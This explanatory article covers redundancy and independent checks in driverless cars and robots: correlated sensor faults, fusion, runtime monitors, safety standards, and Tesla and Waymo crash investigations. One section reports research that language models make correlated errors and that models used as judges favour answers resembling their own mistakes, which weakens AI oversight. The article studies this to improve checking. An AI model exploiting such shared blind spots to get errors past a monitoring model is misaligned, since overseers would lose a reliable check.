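A miss in these data isn't necessarily dangerous, either. Cao and colleagues counted a miss whenever a detector's outline of an object did not overlap the labelled outline enough, so a detector that found a car but placed it somewhat off its true position could be counted as missing it. Many of the objects were far away, and some would have posed no threat to the car. Mobileye, by contrast, counts only errors that inevitably lead to a crash. The results also cover only single moments, whereas a moving car gets many chances to detect the same pedestrian. Those chances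 aren't independent either, since a van that hides someone from both sensors now will probably still hide them a tenth of a second later.

Sensors that work on different principles can still miss the same objects, so a company that wants to multiply their miss rates to estimate how often they all fail together has to show that the misses are independent.

### Faults that reach several sensors

Distance and obstruction can defeat a camera and a lidar that are both working as designed. Sensors can also break or drift for a common reason. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, catalogue what can go wrong with cameras, lidars and radars, and they group the faults by cause instead of by sensor. Several of the calibration and software faults on their list can occur in all three types:

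- vibration shifts the sensors relative to one another
- readings carry the wrong time
- the program that passes on a sensor's data crashes
- software loses readings or puts them in the wrong order

A fault may be possible in every type of sensor, but whether one event causes it in all of them at once depends on what the sensors share. Suppose a car's camera and lidar sit on the same roof bracket, and a knock turns the bracket by one degree. Both sensors will then place an object 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres to the side of its true position, so comparing their readings won't reveal the error. If only the camera turns, the readings will differ, and the car may be able to detect the fault.

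A shared clock has the same effect. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second. If the clock stamps the data from both sensors a tenth of a second late, both will place a stationary object 3 metres from its true position, even though they work on different physical principles.

Rain, snow and dirt can also impair cameras, lidars and radars, though in different ways and to different degrees. Fog impairs radar much less than it does cameras and lidars. Faults can also combine. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a camera and lidar that have drifted out of alignment and are operating in fog, which makes it even harder to match what the two detect.

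They also warn that fusion can hide a failing sensor. If software gives a dirty camera less weight, the car may keep driving well and nobody learns of the problem. The car then has less redundancy than its designers think, and the next fault may leave it with no good source of data.

To help engineers look for such problems, the team released a toolkit with 94 routines that add artificial faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. An engineer could apply a timing fault to two sensors at once and see whether the car's software detects it. Neither the catalogue nor the toolkit can provide a value for β, because β depends on how often each fault occurs in a particular vehicle.

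### Asking a second language model

Software agents often use a second language model to review the first model's answer or vote alongside it. This check is cheap to run, and models from different companies might seem about as independent as programs written by different authors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

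The 60% figure matters for voting because two wrong models can outvote a correct third only if they give the same wrong answer, as the frozen sensors did on flight 888T. If their wrong answers differ, all three models disagree, which at least shows that something is wrong.

Errors in the answer keys may account for part of the agreement. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of this kind, contain errors. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake. This affects the best models most, because they make few real mistakes, so their errors may be less correlated than they look. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when models screened job applications.

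*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap after accounting for each model's accuracy. It found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Such a judge tends to accept the errors it would have made itself, which are the ones it most needs to catch. Mistakes also became more similar as models became more capable. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed, but the trend gives little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

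Asking a second model from another company is better than asking the same model twice, and it will catch some errors. It helps least when both models depend on the same reading. Ten models that all read the same false "file saved" message count as one source.

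## How are checks built into robots and vehicles?

Designers can place a check at several points between a sensor and an action. An aircraft computer may compare raw readings, while a driverless car may compare finished lists of obstacles. A factory robot may have a separate scanner that can override the rest of its software and stop it. An early comparison is usually simpler, but it can't catch mistakes the software makes later.

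### Voting among like sensors

Aircraft often carry three sensors of the same kind and use the middle reading. If three altimeters read 217, 216 and 0 feet, the middle value is 216, whereas the average is about 144. One bad reading can't push the middle value outside the range of the two good ones, and the method works without diagnosing the fault. It doesn't catch faults that affect two sensors in the same way, such as the water that froze two vanes on flight 888T.

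Voting software can also fail when only one source is wrong. On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas Flight 72 pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of three air-data units had sent brief, false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers normally averaged two of the three angles. If one angle strayed too far from the middle value, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. A second spike arrived just as that period ended, and the computers accepted it. The weakness was in the algorithm, since the aircraft had enough sensors to correct one error.

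### Two channels that can each drive the car

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) explains how the company keeps its camera-only and radar-lidar channels separate. Each has to detect everything that matters on the road and build its own environment model. Mobileye tested each channel in its own fleet to make sure either could drive without the other. In the finished car, the camera channel is the main one and the radar-lidar channel is the backup.

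This design can catch errors in software as well as in sensors, because each channel interprets its own data. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the car can also keep driving if one channel fails, whereas a car that fuses its sensor data early would have to stop.

Mobileye also claims that it can validate each channel with tens of thousands of hours of driving data. It has said in one place that a fused system would need millions of hours and in another that it would need hundreds of millions, but it doesn't show the calculation for either figure. The reduction in data depends on the two channels rarely missing the same objects, and the nuScenes results for cameras and lidar give reason to doubt that this holds.

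If only one of the two channels detects an obstacle, a cautious rule is to brake. The car then misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it, but it also brakes for every false obstacle that either one reports. If each channel reports a false obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and at different times, the car will brake needlessly about twice in 1,000 hours.

False obstacles can be dangerous too. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. They ran 18,356 simulations and fed false information to the car's control software in 9,661 of them. Missed vehicles, phantom vehicles and late information each significantly raised the odds of a collision. The study covered only one kind of junction, so it can't show how the risks from missed and phantom vehicles compare on other roads.

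Braking also doesn't help with questions such as which lane the car is in. For such cases, Mobileye described a scheme in 2024 in which a primary system gives an answer, a guardian system judges whether it is valid, and a fallback system supplies another answer if the guardian rejects the first. As with a two-out-of-three vote, a single failure can't produce a wrong result, but the three systems don't have to produce the same kind of answer.

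### Why fusion is not redundancy

Many recent designs fuse sensor data inside a neural network. One part of the network converts the camera images into a grid seen from above, and another does the same with the lidar data. The network then combines the grids and produces a single list of objects. This usually improves accuracy, but it leaves no separate camera and lidar conclusions to compare, and the network may never have learned to work with only one sensor.

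*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested two detectors that combine camera and lidar data. It scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, rewarding a detector for finding objects in the right places and penalising false detections. With both sensors working, BEVFusion scored 68.5 and TransFusion scored 64.5. Without most of the lidar data, they scored 7.9 and 3.4, losses of 89% and 95%.

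The test was also milder than a complete lidar failure. Xie and colleagues kept the lidar points in the 90 degrees ahead of the car, because none of the fused detectors worked at all without lidar. Losing the cameras reduced BEVFusion's performance by only about 9% and TransFusion's by about 11%.

The images still contained useful information, since a version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone scored 35.6, more than four times as much as the fused version that had lost most of its lidar data. The fused network had evidently come to depend so heavily on lidar that it could not use its cameras well without it.

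Some newer detectors do much better. The table gives scores with every lidar point removed or every camera image blanked. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) introduced MoME and compared it with the detectors listed above it. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested the detector in the last row.

| Detector | Built for missing sensors? | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
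|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | no | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| SparseFusion | no | 71.0 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| UniBEV | yes | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| CMT | yes | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | yes | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| SB-BEVFusion | yes | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |

MoME keeps about 60% of its score without lidar. Some of the loss is unavoidable because cameras measure distance poorly. Without lidar, MoME does at least as well as DETR3D, an older camera-only detector that scored 34.9 in the same comparison. Newer detectors don't always keep more of their score when lidar is lost. SB-BEVFusion, from 2026, keeps only 30%, compared with 55% for the older UniBEV.

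MoME is a detector trained on examples of which a third lacked lidar data and another third lacked camera images. It has three final stages, which use lidar, cameras or both, and a router chooses one for each possible object. When the lidar data was missing, the router sent 92% of objects to the camera stage. In simulated fog, it sent 99% to the stage that uses both sensors, compared with 94% in normal conditions. That may be the best choice, since MoME still scored 67.9 in fog, but the router's choices don't indicate that fog has impaired a sensor.

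*SARFusion* (2026) makes the related criticism that many robust fusion methods focus on predefined kinds of damage or the loss of a whole sensor. A detector can do well in tests of those cases and still fail when a sensor degrades in some other way.

Both sensors can also drop out at once. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) removed camera and lidar data at random and independently. When each was missing half the time, so that both were missing about a quarter of the time, CMT's score fell from 70.1 to 27.2. A module that predicted the missing data from earlier moments raised it to 44.2.

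Such a prediction can track a parked car during a brief gap, but it can't reveal a pedestrian who steps into the road during that gap. The module also uses its earlier predictions to make later ones, so errors can build up as the gap continues.

These scores don't measure how a car would behave. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which fuses camera and lidar data. They ran it in simulation with and without sensor faults, such as a cracked lens or a lidar knocked out of position, so they could attribute unsafe behavior to a fault if it occurred only when the fault was present. More than 60% of the violations they found also occurred in tests with a real vehicle, so fusion had not prevented them.

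### A simple checker that can take over

The main software of a robot or car may be too complicated for anyone to prove correct. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs the complex controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. A switch keeps the complex controller in charge only while the simple one could still bring the system to safety. Aerospace engineers call this pattern *runtime assurance*.

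For a car approaching a wall, the simple controller might only brake. The switch has to act while the distance to the wall is still at least

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration).

At 10 metres per second, with a 0.2-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 2 + 10 = 12 metres. The switch therefore takes over at that distance, whatever the complex software is planning.

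The rule fails if the measured distance is wrong. Suppose the car's lidar overstates distances by 5 metres, and the checker uses the same lidar. The switch will act when the wall is only 7 metres away, and the car will hit it at about 7 metres per second.

A checker with its own sensors, like the Volvo braking system that Uber disabled in Tempe, can also catch some sensor faults. By contrast, the automatic ground-collision system that the US Air Force began fielding on F-16 fighters in 2014 relies on the aircraft's estimate of its position and a stored map of the terrain. The system can save a pilot who has lost consciousness or become disoriented, but a large error in that estimate could make it act too late.

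The design also needs a safe fallback. Braking often works for a car, but a drone can't simply stop its motors. Even a cautious manoeuvre can cause harm if the environment model is wrong, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull out of traffic.

### Monitors that compare modules

Apollo version 7 processes lidar, camera and radar data separately before fusing the results, so a monitor can compare the lists of obstacles. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* describes such a monitor, which runs 18 tests. There are six pairs of lists, including pairs that compare a sensor with the fused result, and three tests for each pair:

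- whether the two lists contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both cover
- whether the positions of matching obstacles differ by less than 2.5 metres
- whether matching obstacles have the same label, such as car or pedestrian

A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which list contains the error, so the researchers tried several programs that infer the most likely faults from all 18 results. The best was a *factor graph*, a probability model that learned from past examples which faults tend to occur with which test results.

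The researchers ran Apollo in a driving simulator, in scenarios that included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys in the road. The simulator supplied the true positions of the obstacles. They used 165 of the 1,650 sets of test results for the final test.

In 93.3% of cases, the factor graph correctly identified whether a given fault was present. It was more accurate for faults in the lists of obstacles (96.7%) than for faults in the modules that produced the lists (83.0%). These figures make it look better at finding faults than it is, because most possible faults are absent most of the time, and correctly reporting that a fault is absent counts as a right answer. In one breakdown of the results, 85.2% of the faults that the factor graph reported were real, but it found only 67.1% of the real faults.

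Raising an alarm whenever any test failed worked better for the simpler task of detecting whether anything was wrong at all. This basic rule was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the factor graph, which sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. The basic rule may be better for a car that only has to slow down when something is wrong, but engineers looking for the faulty module need the factor graph.

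The researchers also simulated a deer crossing the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so a test failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop, so braking at the alarm would have prevented the crash. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

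But the monitor also raised no alarm for a few metres. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and neither the lidar nor the camera software detected it. Their lists agreed, so every test passed. A monitor of this kind can't detect an obstacle that every module covering the area misses. The researchers suggest adding a test that takes earlier detections into account, since a deer that has left the radar's view is probably still there.

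Comparing modules takes little time, as the factor graph processed one set of results in less than a millisecond on average. The evidence for this method comes from a simulator, though, and real sensors may disagree more often for harmless reasons.

### Detecting failures in robots that learn

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Given the instruction "put the cup in the sink", for example, it controls a robot arm without first producing a list of objects. Because the model has no separate modules to compare, researchers have looked for signs of failure inside it or in its behaviour.

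In 2025, Qiao Gu and colleagues introduced SAFE, a small program that reads the internal activity of a robot's vision-language-action model and estimates how likely the robot is to fail at its task. They trained it on successful and failed attempts at some tasks and tested it on others, using three such models in simulation and on real robots. SAFE balanced accuracy and early warning better than the alternatives they compared, which suggests that the models contain some information about failure that carries over to new tasks.

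SAFE sets its alarm level with a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. In a simple version, engineers record the highest failure score in each of 99 successful attempts and set the alarm just above the 95th-lowest score. If the next successful attempt comes from the same conditions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The method doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, and the 5% figure may no longer hold if someone changes the lighting or moves the robot to another kitchen.

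A detector can also monitor the robot from outside. In 2024, Christopher Agia and colleagues developed one called Sentinel for robots that learn by imitation. One part checks whether the robot's planned movements stay consistent from moment to moment. The other uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. Together they caught 18% more failures than either did alone, because some failing robots move erratically while others move smoothly but do the wrong thing.

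These detectors mostly add another interpretation of the same readings. If a glass is almost invisible to the camera, the robot may close its gripper on nothing, and a detector that uses the same images may also classify the grasp as a success. A sensor that measures how far the gripper has closed, or how much weight the arm is carrying, would be a more independent check.

### What the safety standards ask for

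The main standards for cars and industrial robots set reliability targets, require evidence of independence or call for developers to look for particular kinds of hazard. None of them specifies how many sensors to fit.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics in road vehicles. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Designers may split a D requirement between two elements and develop each to a lower grade, for example both to B, or one to C and the other to A. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the designers must show that the two are sufficiently independent. Two copies of one program don't qualify without such evidence. If a fused detector scores zero without lidar, its camera part probably couldn't count as a separate element either.

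*Monitoring of Perception Systems* notes that ISO 26262 covers electronics more fully than algorithms. ISO 21448 fills part of that gap by covering hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a low sun dazzling a working camera. Developers have to search for conditions that trigger these hazards, reduce the risk from those they find, and provide evidence that the remaining unknown risk is acceptably low. One possible remedy is to add a different kind of sensor, but developers can also keep the car off certain roads. UL 4600, a standard for highly automated vehicles, requires a documented argument that the vehicle is safe but does not prescribe any technology.

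The rules for industrial machinery come closest to setting a number for how much independent sensing a system needs. ISO 13849 grades safety functions from a to e by how often they may fail dangerously. Level d covers rates between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in 10 million. In the standard's Category 3 designs, no single fault may disable the safety function, which usually requires two channels. Designs must also score at least 65 points out of 100 for measures, such as separating cables or using different technologies, that guard against common-cause failures. But two channels don't always require two sensors, because one safety-rated laser scanner can contain both.

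ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, uses these grades. Its 2011 edition required level d with a Category 3 structure by default, and the 2025 edition states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly. A robot may use an ordinary camera and a neural network to find parts in a bin. But if its safety depends on stopping when a person approaches, the detection and the stop must go through equipment with the required safety rating, such as a certified scanner connected to a safety controller. An error in the robot's own perception of the person then doesn't disable the stop.

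The 2025 edition also includes a method for calculating how far the robot must stay from a person. It adds the distance the person could walk before the robot stops, the distance the robot travels while reacting and braking, how far someone can reach in before the scanner responds, and the uncertainty in both positions. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second toward a robot moving at 1 metre per second, which reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 0.64 metres and the robot covers 0.25. With 0.2 metres for reach and 0.1 for uncertainty, the robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.19 metres away. A faster or more precise scanner would shorten that distance, but adding a second scanner of the same kind would not.

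## Do driverless cars need lidar and radar as well as cameras?

The main safety standards don't specify which sensors a driverless car must carry, so manufacturers choose, and two of the best-known American companies have chosen differently. Tesla relies on cameras and has never sold a car with lidar. According to Digital Trends, it removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, in 2022. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, fits its newest cars with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

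### What Tesla and Waymo claim

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive by sight, so a car with cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to do the same. In 2019 he called lidar "a fool's errand". He also thinks radar can make a car less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he told the site's editor that Tesla's cameras had become so good that adding radar gave the software more noise relative to useful information. He conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Musk didn't reply when the editor pointed him to some that did.

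Fewer sensors also make a car cheaper, which helps Tesla sell more cars and record more driving. In a post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla claimed that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day, nearly as many as the 220 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven in total with nobody at the wheel. People drive many of Tesla's miles, but the company can still use the recordings to train its software on rare events. More training data won't help the software detect a car that glare has completely hidden, though, if the image is the same as one of an empty road.

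Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, answered this argument in a talk in August 2026 without naming Tesla. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* reports that he accepted that people can drive with just their eyes, and called cameras a reasonable choice for matching human drivers or building a driver-assistance product. But he thinks a driverless car should be much safer than a person, and that with weak sensing its safety "flattens out way too early". He said each further step in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the one before. He also described a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar identified a pedestrian whom the cameras could barely detect.

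The two men disagree less than their slogans suggest. Dolgov accepts that cameras may be enough to drive as well as people, and Musk has accepted that a good radar would improve on cameras. The remaining dispute is over how safe a driverless car has to be, and whether the extra sensors add enough to justify their cost and the work of reconciling their readings. Dolgov's dust storm example doesn't settle this, because Waymo chose it and it doesn't show how often such cases arise.

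### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light. It captures finer detail than lidar or radar, and only it can distinguish a red light from a green one. But it doesn't measure distance directly. A 1.7-metre adult 50 metres away and a 1.2-metre child about 35 metres away have the same height in a picture, so software has to judge their distance from other clues, such as where their feet touch the road. Cameras work poorly in the dark, when the sun shines into the lens, and when fog, dust or dirt gets in the way.

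Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it works as well at night as during the day, and it captures the shape of objects accurately. But fog, dust and heavy rain scatter laser light too, and a small or dark object may reflect very little of it.

Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust and don't depend on daylight. It also measures speed directly, because an object's motion changes the frequency of the reflected signal. When an object approaches at 10 metres per second, the reflection of a typical 77-gigahertz signal comes back at a frequency about 5,100 cycles per second higher. Ordinary radar measures direction poorly. If it can't separate objects less than 3 degrees apart, at 100 metres it blurs together objects less than about 5 metres apart, a distance wider than a traffic lane. It may therefore be unable to tell a car stopped in the lane from a metal sign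 beside it.

Lidar helps a camera-based car most at night, and radar helps most in thick fog, which impairs both cameras and lidar. Cameras and lidar tend to miss the same objects, but together they still miss far fewer than either does alone.

### Does a second sensor confuse the car?

In principle, another sensor reading can't make a good decision worse, because the software can ignore it. But engineers have to write or train the software to ignore the right readings, and Musk's objection is that this is hard.

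Suppose a stopped car blocks the lane on one in 1,000 occasions. The radar detects it 90% of the time, and falsely reports a stopped car 1% of the time when the lane is clear. In good light the camera misses only one stopped car in 1,000. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the chance that a car is really there is about one in 11,000, and braking would almost always be a mistake. Now suppose glare makes the camera miss half of all stopped cars. The same pair of readings then means a chance of about one in 23, and the car should slow down. (This treats the two sensors' errors as unrelated.)

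Musk is therefore right about software that gives radar the same weight in all conditions. But that doesn't mean the car is better off without radar. The software has to monitor how well the cameras are working, and this matters even more in a car that has only cameras.

Tesla's history of needless braking doesn't settle whether cameras are enough. The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* says owners had filed 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by February 2022. Most came after Tesla began removing radar, but some of the cars may still have had it, and publicity may have prompted some of the complaints. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026, after Tesla updated its software. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its inquiry in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated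 hazard. Better software seems to have mattered at least as much as which sensors the cars had.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The most direct evidence against relying on cameras alone comes from an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

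Glare or dust can obscure any camera's view. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD fails to detect when this happens and to warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced a program to detect impaired camera views in 2021, when it began to drop radar. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the program didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the collision. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

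A car with only cameras has to use its images to detect when those same images are unreliable. That is easy when the whole image turns white, but much harder when haze hides one distant vehicle, because the image may just show what looks like empty road. A radar that kept tracking the vehicle would reveal the problem at once. Radar could therefore serve as an independent check on the cameras even if the car never used it to steer.

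Tesla has responded with changes to its software. It began developing an update to the detection program on June 28, 2024, a day after it sent NHTSA a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also claims that a new way of processing camera data, called direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare. This method could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing discards in bright light, but it can't recover light that fog has stopped from reaching the lens.

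In its letter of July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks it almost certainly shows that radar detects things that cameras miss, but Electrek is guessing from the title, since nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA has published the contents.

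The agency also asked why Tesla had changed its warning for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and what trade-offs Tesla had seen when it reduced false detections and needless braking. Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms, but the car then gives no warning in more of the cases where its cameras are impaired.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12. On August 6, NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of them, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The extension is the latest step on the public record.

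Nine crashes are few for 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA has asked for the mileage driven with FSD but hasn't published a crash rate, and it believes gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes. It is also reviewing six later crashes. The investigation so far gives good reason to think radar would have helped in some of these crashes. It provides less evidence about lidar, which fog and dust can also impair.

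### When there is no driver to warn

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards. The audit doesn't mention the choice of sensors, but that choice matters more in a car without these controls. If the cameras fail, a passenger can't respond to a warning by taking over, so the car itself has to respond.

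A car with only cameras can be safe in fog if it accurately estimates how far it can see and, like a careful driver, slows down enough to stop within that distance. Suppose it can see 40 metres ahead, takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on the wet road. It can stop within 40 metres from 16 metres per second, or about 36 mph, because it travels 8 metres before braking and 32 while braking. This works less well when dust or low sun suddenly blocks its view, because the car is already going too fast.

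Stopping altogether can also be dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on freeways at night in October 2025 and were hit by trucks. A driver died in each crash, and Tesla's driver-assistance software was active in both. The reason for the stops is unknown because Tesla blacked out the descriptions it gave NHTSA. The software may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or it may have stopped the cars because the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill and weren't responding.

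Tesla's restrictions in Austin suggest that darkness is still a problem for its cars. When the robotaxi service opened in June 2025, it ran from 6 a.m. to midnight. In October 2026 Tesla moved closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., still an hour earlier than at launch. Musk explained that the cars still had to learn to detect "grey kittens on grey tarmac", according to Digital Trends. Waymo's roughly 4,000 driverless cars operate around the clock.

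Lidar would help detect a grey kitten, since it doesn't need contrast or daylight, but it wouldn't make the task easy. If its laser pulses are 0.1 degrees apart, they land about 9 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a kitten 20 centimetres long and 10 tall would reflect only two or three of them. At 20 metres it would reflect about 16. Lidar and radar also don't cover every place an animal can be. In October 2025 a Waymo car killed a well-known shop cat in San Francisco. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away.

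### Mistakes that more sensors don't prevent

Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Waymo recalled its software over this in late 2025 and finished updating the fleet that November. But Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after the fix. The agency has opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked.

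Any of Waymo's sensors should detect a school bus, which is large and close. But the car also has to establish whether the bus's lights are flashing red. Lidar and radar can't measure colour, so despite having 23 sensors, the car depends on its cameras for this, with some help from lidar if it can pick out the bus's extended stop sign. The software then has to apply the rule correctly. NHTSA hasn't yet published which step failed.

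A parked vehicle can hide a person from every sensor at once. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked SUV. Waymo reported that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that estimate is right, the car responded well once the child came into view, but NHTSA is investigating whether it should have been driving more slowly near a school.

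Uber's test car in Tempe and the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco also carried several kinds of sensor, and both detected the person they hit but misinterpreted the readings. Cars with only cameras also misinterpret what they detect. NHTSA is separately investigating 2.88 million Teslas after more than 50 reports of traffic violations with FSD, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Weißenberg (2026) argues in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, an article for a German engineers' newspaper, that neither cameras alone nor combined sensors yet recognise unusual scenes reliably.

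These cases are fair evidence that lidar isn't enough to make a car safe, but they are a weak argument for leaving it out, because a company can fix its software and keep the sensors.

### Can crash rates settle the question?

Waymo has published the most detailed figures. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. They also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

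The team counted Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, they used police records from the same counties, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This correction favours Waymo and could reasonably be smaller, but it is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

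The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using insurance claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers did. This is useful because insurance claims come from a different source than police reports, although Waymo helped produce both studies.

There is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on city streets. But it doesn't show that lidar or radar is the reason, since Waymo and Tesla differ in many other ways.

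| | Waymo robotaxis | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla cars with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | cameras, lidar, radar | cameras | cameras |
| Person on board to intervene | no | at first yes, later not in every car | yes, the driver |
| Miles without such a person | 220 million | 380,000 | none |
| Hours | day and night | until 11 p.m. in Austin | whenever the driver chooses |
| Routes | mapped areas of chosen cities | chosen cities | wherever the system is available |

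Tesla's 380,000 driverless miles, a figure also from Carscoops, are too few for a useful comparison. If human drivers on the same streets have four injury crashes per million miles, a robotaxi exactly as safe as they are would average about 1.5 over that distance and have a 22% chance of having none. A record with no injury crashes would therefore be weak evidence that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

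Between June 2025 and mid-January 2026, Tesla reported 14 crashes of its Austin robotaxis to NHTSA. Most of the cars still carried an employee who could intervene, so these crashes don't show how the software would have done alone. The count also includes minor bumps and collisions that another driver may have caused, and Tesla withheld its descriptions of what happened. Tesla's crashes per mile therefore can't be fairly compared with Waymo's rate of injury crashes.

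Supervision makes the figures for FSD even harder to interpret, because an alert driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, and a driver can also cause one. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that investigators found the driver had overridden FSD in one fatal crash. In November 2026, federal records listed three more fatal crashes in which FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot was reportedly engaged, but Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, note that redactions limit what the public can learn from the records.

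Tesla claims that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. But NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* that a later version of the 2026 Model Y was the first car to pass its new tests of driver-assistance features. The result shows that a car without lidar or radar can do well on set tasks, but the tests assume that a person is driving.

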